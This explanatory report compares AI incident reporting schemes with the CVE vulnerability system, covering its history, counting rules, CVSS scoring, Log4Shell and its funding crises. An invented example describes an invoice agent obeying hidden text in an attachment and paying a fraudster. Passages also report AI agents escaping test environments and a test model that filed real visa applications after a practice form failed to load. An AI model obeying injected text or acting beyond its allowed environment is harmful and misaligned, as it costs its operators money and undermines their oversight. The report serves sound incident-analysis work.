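# AI incident reporting and shared databases, compared with the CVE system in information security

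## What an AI incident report is and why anyone would share one

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system played a part in actual harm, loss or a breach of policy. It identifies the system, describes what happened and the damage that followed, and gives the cause and remedy if known. Some reports stay in a company's files. Others go to a regulator in confidence, or into databases that anyone can search, so that others can avoid repeating the failure. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have filed similar reports on their own incidents for decades, but the practice is newer in AI. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries), Perset and Aranda (2024) still called "AI incident" an "emerging term".

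Incident reporting became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a bank account) escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' computers. Fischer and Presta observed in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the companies involved decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Zaheed Kara argued in a GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports these events, investigates them independently or shares the lessons with the rest of the industry.

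### One failure, from event to record

The following case is invented. A kitchen equipment wholesaler in Ohio uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens emailed invoices, checks them against orders and releases the money. On 10 March a fraudster sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier. The file contains a line in white type on a white background, which no clerk would see, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update its records. The agent updates them and pays the fraudster $18,400. On 19 March the real supplier calls to ask for its money. The bookkeeper traces the payment, turns the agent off and writes to its vendor, which ships a corrected version on 2 April.

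A report on the case might look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Invoice agent, release 4.2, built on another company's language model and connected to the wholesaler's email |
| What happened | 10 March: agent alters bank details and pays. 19 March: supplier complains, bookkeeper turns agent off |
| Harm | $18,400 lost; one supplier paid nine days late or more |
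| Cause | Agent treated hidden text in an attachment as an instruction; nobody had to approve the change of bank details |
| Fix | 2 April: release 4.3 handles attachments as data only; a person now approves every change of bank details |

Even these few lines leave room for dispute. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD and a Georgetown University research centre. All of them cover timeline, system, cause and impact, but the details vary. The Commission's template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term. For the wholesaler, it could mean 19 March, when the agent stopped, 2 April, when the vendor repaired it, or the day the bank refunds the money, if it does.

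Specifying the AI system involved in an incident is hard. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, AI developers say they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location. Most existing forms have a field for the model's name but collect the other details only as free text, or not at all.

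The cause is the hardest part to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent failures into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent. In this incident, the software passed attachments to the model without marking them as untrusted. Contextual factors come from the setting, such as the doctored invoice and the agent's unchecked power over bank details. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's own processing, and here the agent treated a stranger's text as an order from its owner. An investigator needs the agent's activity logs, the system's documentation and information about its tools to determine which of these factors mattered. The bookkeeper has little of this, so if she files alone, she can report the harm exactly but will have to guess at the cause.

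### Incident, near-miss, hazard, vulnerability and flaw

The payment of 10 March is an *incident*: real money went to a thief. Suppose that a week earlier the agent had tried to pay the same fraudster and the bank's filter had blocked the transfer. That would be a *near-miss*, an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The wording adapts a definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from three US agencies on "control incidents", meaning significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. (The theft is not one of those, because the agencies count an attacker's hidden text as an instruction.)

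A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The wholesaler created one by letting a single agent both change bank details and release money, and the hazard would have existed even if no fraudster had written. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that an attacker can exploit, such as the software's failure to separate an attachment's text from its owner's instructions. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has occurred. This includes the weakness above as well as faults that need no attacker, such as a tendency to pay the same invoice twice.

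One failure can therefore fit several categories, and people filing a report have to choose which apply. On the form that Longpre and colleagues designed, they answer two yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, and could someone with bad intent use it? For the stolen payment, both answers are yes, so it is both an incident and a vulnerability. If a security researcher had found the same weakness in February, before it caused harm, it would have been only a vulnerability. A double-payment fault that a tester catches before release is a hazard, because it has not caused harm and an attacker could not use it.

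Usage is less consistent outside that form. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and distinguish them mainly by profession, with safety engineers using the first and security specialists the second. The bigger disagreement concerns near-misses. Perset and Aranda reserve "incident" for actual harm and place near-misses under hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to edit, counts near-misses as incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines the database's incidents as alleged "harm or near harm" events and uses "issue" for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The transfer that the bank blocked would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions and an incident under the database's. It would be neither under the EU's AI Act because, as Sidhu and colleagues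 note, the Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened.

Whether a real case counts as an incident also depends on the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. When a practice copy of a government form failed to load, a model under test searched for the form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. This is an incident if breaches of policy count, but under the OECD's definition it is probably a hazard at most, because it is hard to say who was harmed.

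Incidents are also harder to count than vulnerabilities. If attackers use the same white-on-white line to rob forty more wholesalers, a list of vulnerabilities needs one entry, while a list of incidents needs one or forty-one, depending on its rules. McGregor and colleagues proposed filing the repeats as "variants" of the first incident when the causes, the system and the kind of harm are the same. This saves editors a great deal of work, but it also makes the number of incidents in a database a poor measure of how much harm AI does.

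### Four choices behind every scheme

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares established reporting systems in nine American industries along seven dimensions. Most AI schemes can be distinguished by what people report, who reports it, whether they have to, and who may read the reports.

A reporting scheme can collect weaknesses or events. A weakness can be recorded before it harms anyone, and whoever maintains the software can often fix it. An event shows what the weakness did, whom it affected, and how badly. If AI resembles medicine, a scheme that accepts only events that caused harm discards most of its potential evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate from elsewhere in health care that near-misses may occur up to 300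 times as often as harm. Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting the AI near-misses needed to calculate one.

It matters who reports an incident because different parties know different things about it. In the invented case, the bookkeeper knows about the loss, the vendor knows the software, and the developer of the underlying model may hold records that neither of them can see. Automatic monitoring does not remove the need for human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A regulator that waits for victims to write in will hear from few of them, because people tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer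 or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

Journalists and researchers can report some of the incidents that developers don't. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that independent reporting has become urgent because so many agents now run outside the control of the largest developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. When a model runs on someone else's machine, its developer may have no logs to report from.

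Reporting can be voluntary or mandatory. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, distinguish mandatory reporting by organisations under regulation, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups under clear guidelines, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. They recommend combining all three because each misses incidents that the others catch. Mandatory reporting does produce many reports. By one estimate that Wei and Heim quote, manufacturers under legal obligation submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. But a legal duty covers only the incidents that fit its definitions. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, companies did not report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed the loophole, consumer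 complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

The last choice is who may read a report: the company concerned, a regulator, other companies, or everyone. Of the 12 reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, nine allowed public disclosure, eight belonged to organisations that coordinate with others, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Reports with a wider readership tend to contain less detail. Ezell and colleagues note that existing AI incident databases, which rely on voluntary contributions, usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written-out reasoning that might explain why it obeyed a forged invoice.

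These choices constrain one another. The industry learns most from a reporting system when people volunteer what they know, but the system needs names and penalties to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim found few systems that manage both, because someone who expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer information.

### Who pays for a report and who gains from it

The vendor of the invoice agent has repaired its product by 2 April and must decide whether to publish a full account. Suppose, in this invented example, that publishing would cost it $60,000 in staff time, lawyers' fees and lost sales. Two hundred other companies sell agents with the same weakness, and each would avoid $2,000 of expected losses by reading the account, for a total of $400,000. The vendor itself would gain almost nothing, because it has already learned the lesson. If *c* is the filer's cost, *b* its own benefit and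 *B* everyone else's benefit, the filer publishes only if *b* > *c*, but the group as a whole is better off whenever *b* + *B* > *c*. Here, by staying silent, the vendor saves $60,000 and leaves the group $340,000 worse off. Economists call *B* a positive externality, a benefit that goes to people other than the one who pays for it.

The main drawbacks of reporting are harder to measure in dollars, but there is good evidence that they deter people. According to Wei and Heim, individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if their reports were protected from legal discovery, which lets each side in a lawsuit obtain the other's internal documents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes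 the same reluctance among AI developers. Competition adds to this reluctance. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with their rivals, even when the rivals' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses the benefit of pooling reports, which can reveal weaknesses common to several systems that no single company would recognise from its own records. It also describes the burden as modest, since it falls on a company only when something goes wrong and regulators can ask for less paperwork when the event is minor. That is a fair point about the size of *c*, but the company that reports still bears it. The hope that rivals will report in return does not change this, because a vendor can read their published reports whether or not it files any of its own.

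Some companies report anyway, as Anthropic did over the visa forms. The forms had landed on a government website, where officials might have found them first, so Anthropic had an incentive that the invoice vendor lacks. For less visible failures, a reporting scheme has to change companies' incentives. It can penalise companies that don't report, and it can make reporting less risky through anonymity or a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal consequences of a report for whoever submits it.

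People designing such schemes for AI usually cite two precedents. One is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), information security's public list of software vulnerabilities, from which McGregor and colleagues took the idea of recording a risk separately from an event. The other is aviation's confidential incident reporting. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) trace the AI incident databases to aviation's practice of learning collectively from failure, and add that the AI versions cover many industries and have no investigators comparable to aviation's. In the wholesaler's case, a list of vulnerabilities could record the weakness in release 4.2 but not the missing $18,400. A confidential report could include the bookkeeper's whole account of the event, if she trusted the people reading it.

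## How the CVE system was built and how it works

Each entry on the CVE list, called a CVE Record, has a unique number (its CVE ID) and a short description, so a scanner vendor and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same vulnerability. The list does little else; severity scores, searchable product data and warnings about attacks mostly come from other schemes that use CVE IDs. A proposal for "a CVE for AI" can mean the list alone or the list together with these other schemes.

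### Many names for one hole

In the late 1990s MITRE, a non-profit company that does technical work for the US government, wanted to combine the results of its security tools. Some scanned its network for weaknesses, and others raised an alarm when traffic looked like an attack. Each tool had its own list of vulnerabilities and its own names for them.

*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999), by David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, uses the example of a hole in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The hole, known since 1991, let intruders reach files by guessing their identifiers. One commercial database listed it as "nfs-guess", and a rival scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". An advisory from CERT, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, covered it together with other holes under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches".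 Somebody had to read all three descriptions to work out that they overlapped. The scanner had 13 tests for NFS problems, while a search for NFS produced 20 results in one database and 4 in another, and Mann and Christey couldn't tell how many NFS vulnerabilities there were. NFS was not unusual. According to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), one flaw that let outsiders run commands on a web server had ten names in vendors' databases.

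Several groups were already designing shared formats and classifications for a single vulnerability database, but Mann and Christey thought it a mistake to wait for them. They proposed only two fields, a unique name and enough description to distinguish the vulnerability from similar ones, because every extra field would give people more to argue about. They had seen this when they tried to record which operating systems each vulnerability affected. Listing every version and patch required too much testing, and sorting systems into four families (Unix, Microsoft, Macintosh and other) was too crude. If one company could not settle on a format for that field, they reasoned, a whole industry would not agree on many fields.

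CVE's designers found a precedent in chemistry for listing things before classifying them. In 1787, Lavoisier and his colleagues published a plain list of the 33 known elements, which chemists needed before anyone could think of arranging the elements in a table, as Mendeleev did more than 80 years later.

A bare list also saved a lot of work. Translating directly between *n* databases means maintaining a mapping for every pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, which is 45 for ten databases. If each database instead maps its entries to one common list, ten mappings are enough. Mann and Christey admitted that a common list loses some precision, because an entry in one database may cover several entries on the list or only overlap with one. They accepted the loss because nobody was maintaining the direct mappings anyway.

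Their last requirement, a political one, was that the common list be free to use, because the most complete databases belonged to companies that restricted copying. A neutral party might also have to settle disputes over the list. MITRE suited this role because it did not compete with the vendors, as Christey pointed out ten years later in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009).

Mann and Christey presented the paper at a workshop at Purdue University that January. A working group formed and became a 19-member Editorial Board, and the list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Vendors were lukewarm. In an exchange on a mailing list for firewall specialists, Marcus Ranum, whose company made an intrusion detector, called CVE a good start but too basic (see Doty, 1999). He would have had to add over 500 entries to cover his own product's alerts.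 Ted Doty of Internet Security Systems, which owned one of the big commercial databases, objected that CVE lacked operating-system data and gave users no way to sort entries by type or risk (quoted in Aylward, 1999).

Both criticisms were accurate, but they hardly mattered. Seven weeks later, Doty's own employer announced that the new version of its scanner let users select tests by CVE name (CVE Program, 1999). The company only had to add a column to its database, without giving the database up or agreeing with anyone about what belonged in one.

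### From one editorial board to 510 numbering authorities

At first, the CVE system handled every entry centrally. A newly reported problem received a "candidate" number as a placeholder until the Editorial Board gave it a CVE name. The process was careful but slow, and by October 2000 there were 1,077 official entries and another 700 candidates waiting, according to the CVE Program's *2000 News* (2000). The original ID format had four digits after the year, which allowed only 9,999 vulnerabilities a year, and MITRE had to warn users that it would issue a five-digit number by January 2015 at the latest.

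According to slides from the CVE Program's *CVE Services Workshop* (2022), the Board agreed to federate the programme in 2016. Until then, only MITRE's team had assigned IDs and created the entries. Afterwards, the programme asked CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to write their own records. A CNA is an organisation permitted to assign IDs within a set scope, such as "Supplier X's products only". Since December 2020, CNAs have been able to reserve IDs automatically, on demand.

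SecurityWeek counted 260 CNAs in 35 countries at the end of 2022. By May 2026 the total was 510 in 42 countries, plus one with no national affiliation, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Many are vendors that cover their own products. Others are open-source foundations, research groups, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties, which reward people for reporting vulnerabilities.

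Each CNA reports to a Root, an organisation that recruits, trains and supervises CNAs. ENISA became a Root in November 2025 and had 20 CNAs by August 2026, eight of which had moved from MITRE. Roots report to one of two top-level Roots, MITRE or CISA. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors the programme, and its contract with MITRE nearly lapsed in 2025. The CVE Board, which succeeded the Editorial Board, approves the rules and can revoke a CNA's status.

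Federation moved the work of assigning IDs and writing records to organizations that know the affected software. For example, Symfony, a project that makes tools for building websites, used to request IDs from GitHub, the code-hosting company, and some requests took weeks. In November 2026 it became a CNA under the software company Red Hat. Symfony (2026) promises that every security advisory will now have an ID on the day it appears and a full record within a day.

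Awkwardly, a vendor that is a CNA also judges complaints about its own products. Much of the rulebook covers what happens when such a vendor judges badly or doesn't answer.

### From discovery to a published record

Take the invented invoice agent again, and suppose that a security researcher had found its weakness in February, before any thief did. She notices that release 4.2 obeys instructions hidden in an attachment. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), this counts as a vulnerability if exploiting it could damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. (A CNA may not turn her away solely because the product uses AI, though people disagree about which AI flaws fit the definition.)

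Next, she normally reports the weakness privately to the vendor. If she published at once, thieves could use it before customers had a fix, but if she left the timing to the vendor, it might never produce one. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which she tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, whichever comes first. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, made 90 days the customary limit. When the two sides don't trust each other, a third party can help. CIRCL, a response centre in Luxembourg, passes on reports, assists the people who file them and negotiates the timetable (CIRCL, 2026). The CVE Program requires each CNA to publish the disclosure policy it follows, but doesn't impose one.

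While the vendor works on the fix, a CNA reserves an ID but doesn't yet publish any details about the vulnerability. The CNA whose scope fits best, usually the vendor, has the right of first refusal. If the vendor isn't a CNA, it can request an ID from MITRE, the CNA of last resort. MITRE also accepts requests from the researcher if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable.

A vendor can slow this process but cannot veto it. Once a vulnerability is public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or stays silent, a Root must decide whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, have another CNA assign an ID within a further 72 hours. If the vulnerability is still secret, a researcher can open a dispute when the vendor contradicts them. Some vendors accept reports only from people who agree to restrictive terms. Under the August 2026 revision of the rules, a CNA loses its right of first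 refusal if it offers no way to request an ID without such terms.

The CNA should then publish the record within 24 hours of making the ID public, and must do so within 72 hours. The record has to name at least one affected product, describe the vulnerability and its type, and link to at least one public source other than itself. CNAs sometimes miss the deadline, so the ID appears in advisories while the official page is still blank. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* calls this "reserved but public" and invites people to report cases.

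Anyone may dispute a published record's wording or whether the vulnerability exists. MITRE finds that disputes are more common after publication than before, and that these later disputes can arise because a vendor had no process for handling reports. If the parties can't agree, the record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. A CNA can also merge duplicate records, split a record that covers two problems, or reject one. It must give a reason for rejecting a record, so that readers who find the number in an old report can learn what happened to it.

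### When two bugs get one ID

The CVE list only works if people agree on what counts as one vulnerability. The main test is whether a vendor could fix one bug without fixing the other. If so, the two should have separate IDs. If one bug appears only when another has already occurred, they count as one vulnerability and share an ID. Earlier practice relied more on the type of vulnerability. *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft from the programme, proposed the change to the current test.

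Assigning IDs is harder when several products are involved. In the invented example, two hundred other companies sell agents with the same weakness as the wholesaler's. If they all read attachments with the same faulty open-source library, they share one ID, because there is one piece of vulnerable code. If each company wrote its own faulty reader, each product should get a separate ID. The rules also cover products that go wrong because of how they use another product, here the language model. If there is a safe way to use the model, each agent that uses it unsafely gets its own ID. If there isn't, one ID covers them all. Whether AI agents can use a language model safely is an unsettled technical question, and the answer could change the count from one to two hundred.

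By default, a CNA assigns one ID when it isn't sure whether two bugs have separate fixes, and two IDs when it isn't sure whether two products share code. CNAs don't always follow the rules, partly because the basic rule is only that they "should" assign separate IDs. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), in September the Board discussed records that bundle several vulnerabilities, and planned a vote on changing "should" to "must".

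### What other lists add to a CVE Record

Other groups later supplied the fields that Mann and Christey left out, and could do so separately because the CVE ID linked their work.

CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which MITRE first released in 2006, is the classification that the 1999 paper postponed. A CWE entry describes a kind of mistake, such as failing to check input, while a CVE Record describes one occurrence of a mistake in a particular product. CNAs now have to state the type or cause of each vulnerability, and the rules recommend using CWE. Classifying vulnerabilities this way lets a software company see when it keeps making the same error.

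CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of response teams, maintains it. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but version 3.1 is still widely used. Version 3.1 converts the answers to eight questions about a vulnerability into numbers. The table gives the answers for Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in the software Log4j.

| Question | Answer for Log4Shell | Value |
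|---|---|---|
| From where can an attacker strike? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | High | 0.56 |
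| Can the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes ("scope changed") | Selects the formula |

The first four values measure how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The next three combine into a measure of loss, *L*:

*L* = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915

Because the damage can spread, the formula for impact is:

Impact = 7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*L* − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05

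The score is then 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.7, which the system caps at 10.0. If the damage could not spread, impact would be 6.42 × *L* = 5.87, and the score would be 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which the rules round up to 9.8.

FIRST's committee sorted real vulnerabilities into bands of severity and then fitted a formula to them, so the constants have no physical meaning and the decimals suggest more precision than the method has. The answers entered into the formula are also matters of judgement. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026) compares the CNA's scores with those of the government's analysts. For CVE-2025-65104, the CNA answered that an attacker needed local access and some existing privileges. The government's analysts answered that the attack could come over the network and needed no privileges. They gave lack of information as their reason for changing local access to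 network access. The two changes raise the exploitability score from 2.0 to 3.9.

Those analysts work for the NVD (National Vulnerability Database), which belongs to NIST, the US standards agency. The NVD copies CVE Records, and its analysts add severity scores, CWE types and product names in a standard machine-readable form to the records they process. A company's scanner can match the product names against an inventory of installed software. These names are roughly the product data that Mann and Christey gave up on, and producing them requires paid staff.

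CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, opened in November 2021, is the newest of the four. CISA adds a vulnerability only if it has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and users can do something about it. Each entry came with a deadline by which US federal civilian agencies had to act. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) counts 680 additions in 36 months, or about 19 a month. By comparison, CNAs published about 5,000 CVE Records a month in the first four months of 2026, or 20,293 in total, according to jgamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026). An overworked administrator may find a list of 19 vulnerabilities more useful than a score for each of the 5,000.

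### Log4Shell from first report to patch

Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. A feature added in 2013 looked for certain commands in the text being logged and carried them out. An attacker could type such a command into anything a program might log, such as a username or a chat message. Log4j would then contact a server the attacker chose, and the program would run whatever code came back. The invoice agent failed in a similar way, by treating a stranger's text as an instruction.

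| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud reports the vulnerability privately to Apache |
| 26 November | Apache, a CNA, has the ID CVE-2021-44228 reserved |
| 1 December | Earliest attack that the internet company Cloudflare later found in its data |
| 9 December | Working attack code circulates on Twitter and GitHub |
| 10 December | Log4j 2.15.0, the first fixed release, is out; the CVE Record becomes public; CISA adds it to its catalogue |
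| 13–14 December | Apache releases version 2.16.0 and publishes a second ID, CVE-2021-45046, because the first fix was incomplete |
| 17 December | CISA issues an emergency directive to federal agencies |
| 23 December | Agencies' deadline to patch internet-facing systems or take them offline |

Coordinated disclosure gave Apache about two weeks to work on a fix. Someone was already exploiting the vulnerability during that time, on 1 December, and it became public before most users could install the fix. Even so, Apache had the fix nearly ready when the attack code appeared, which it would not have had if Chen had published in November.

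The ID mattered most in the following days. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often inside another component, and their makers had to tell customers which were affected. Under the counting rules, all of these products came under one ID because they shared the vulnerable code. A customer could search hundreds of vendors' notices for CVE-2021-44228 and know that each match was about the same vulnerability, much as Mann and Christey had hoped.

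CWE entries classed the vulnerability as, among other things, a failure to validate input and unsafe handling of data from outside, which was more useful to programmers looking for similar mistakes elsewhere than to anyone patching that week. Managers could see from the CVSS score of 10.0 that they should drop other work. The NVD linked the ID to affected versions of Log4j and to products from companies such as Cisco and Siemens, so that scanners could find them. The NVD could not list every affected product, and CISA ran a separate public list of affected software to which vendors and volunteers contributed. The exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue confirmed that attackers were exploiting the vulnerability and set federal agencies a first deadline of 24 December, which the emergency directive moved to 23 December for systems exposed to the internet.

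A score can change sharply as analysts learn more about a flaw. Apache first rated the second ID, CVE-2021-45046, at 3.7 because it believed the flaw could only disrupt a service. Within days, researchers showed that in some configurations the flaw also let attackers run code, and Apache raised the score to 9.0. A company that prioritized fixes by the first score would have delayed this one.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. One federal department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the vulnerability.

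### What a CVE Record leaves out

The Board also tried to find out how much damage Log4Shell had done. It found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but its data were limited. No authoritative source tracked the attacks across industries or countries, many organisations did not collect the information at all, and reporting was largely voluntary. As a result, there was no reliable list of victims, even though Log4Shell was one of the best-documented vulnerabilities in history. CVE was never meant to provide such a list, because a CVE record describes a weakness in a product. CISA's catalogue records that somebody has exploited the weakness, but not whom they attacked, how often, or how much damage they did.

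The law generally does not require anyone to file, either. The CVE Program calls itself a voluntary effort, and its most severe penalty for a CNA that breaks its rules is removal from the program. Some governments require vulnerability reports, but those reports do not go to the CVE Program. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had reported Log4Shell to Apache first. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to notify authorities of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the Act, warns that people often confuse such a notification with a CVE Record, but filing one does not file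 the other.

A CVE Record isn't an admission of liability. It has no field for negligence or damages, and another organisation can publish it over the vendor's objections, so it doesn't show that the vendor has conceded anything. This is probably one reason companies accept the system, since a record identifies a vulnerability in a product and nearly all products have them. The record can still matter in court, because it fixes a date after which a company could have known about the problem. In January 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission warned that it would use its full legal authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4Shell. The warning was not aimed at Apache for publishing the vulnerability.

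## CVE since 2025: funding, volume and the quality of records

In April 2025 CISA renewed MITRE's contract to run the CVE Program so late that MITRE was preparing to stop adding records. In 2026 AI tools began helping researchers find vulnerabilities faster than people could describe them.

### One day from the end of the contract

On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes a letter in which Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, predicted damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure". MITRE said the existing list would stay online, but no new CVEs would be added after 16 April.

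Late that night CISA exercised an option to extend the contract, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension would last 11 months, to 16 March 2026. CISA did not answer The Record's questions about what would happen after that.

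Accounts of the cause differ. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said that "there was no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue", and that CISA resolved it before the contract lapsed. Another CISA official later blamed a broad internal review of contracts. But Barsoum thanked CISA for having "identified incremental funding", which suggests that someone had to look for money, and CISA was facing deep budget and staffing cuts at the time. Before the extension, a CISA spokesperson quoted by ThreatDown had also said that the contract "will lapse".

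Whichever account is right, a delay inside one agency threatened the whole programme, because nobody else paid for it and no law required CISA to. Moira Bergin, who leads cyber policy work for the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said CISA is allowed to run the programme but is "not specifically tasked with doing it", which makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency to account (Nextgov/FCW, *EU wants to support bedrock cyber vulnerability program, top official says*, 2026).

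### The alternatives

Within a day of MITRE's warning, a group of longtime CVE Board members launched the CVE Foundation to keep the programme going independently. Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains* lists it first among the programme's would-be managers. One commentary, *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, claims that the Foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over, but CISA gave it no chance to prove this. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, argued for keeping the programme under the agency in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*.

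ENISA's European Vulnerability Database is more a supplement to CVE than a rival. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA stressed at a conference in August 2026 that the database relies on CVE IDs. The database gives Europeans a second place to look up vulnerabilities, but it would need a new source of IDs if CVE stopped issuing them. ENISA has also sought more influence inside CVE. About a fifth of the organisations that assign CVE IDs are European, and ENISA wants to become a top-level Root, on a par with CISA and MITRE.

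GCVE, which the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL started in 2025, departs furthest from CVE's original design. Each participating organisation receives its own prefix and issues IDs under its own rules, without waiting for a central body to assign numbers. Existing CVE IDs remain usable under the prefix 0. A lapsed US government contract could not stop all the participants at once. But no central body decides whether two of them have numbered the same vulnerability, which is the confusion Mann and Christey set out to end in 1999.

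The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, recommends in *CVE at a Crossroads* that a new global catalogue succeed CVE. The catalogue would have more open governance, and other countries would contribute money and staff. The United States has always been CVE's only funder, so other governments would be starting to pay for something they have always had free.

### The new contract and the amendment in Congress

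The March 2026 deadline passed without a crisis. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the March expiry. Its unnamed sources said that CVE appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE Board had heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CISA told CSO that the programme was "fully funded". Outsiders can verify little of this, and daily.dev's summary of the article describes the contract as opaque even to Board members.

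Congress could give the programme a firmer footing by writing it into law. In June 2026, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported on a plan to attach such a measure to the annual defence bill. Two House Democrats, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, submitted it. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to work at CISA, compared it with current practice in an article for runZero (2026):

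| | Current practice | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the programme | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | CISA |
| Board | 21 full members and 3 liaisons | At most 15 members, up to 7 of them permanent |
| CISA's power over the Board | Three seats, no power to appoint others | Director appoints the rotating members but can remove members only for cause |
| Money | CISA pays year by year | Funds stay available until spent; foreign contributions allowed |

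Beardsley liked much of it. The present Board can't make MITRE update the website or enforce better data, and he was "desperate" for a board with that authority. He was less impressed by the requirement for a ten-year modernisation plan, because the programme's problems with volume need to be solved sooner. His main worry was that other countries might build their own systems if CVE became explicitly part of the US government, though he noted that they readily cooperate with NASA.

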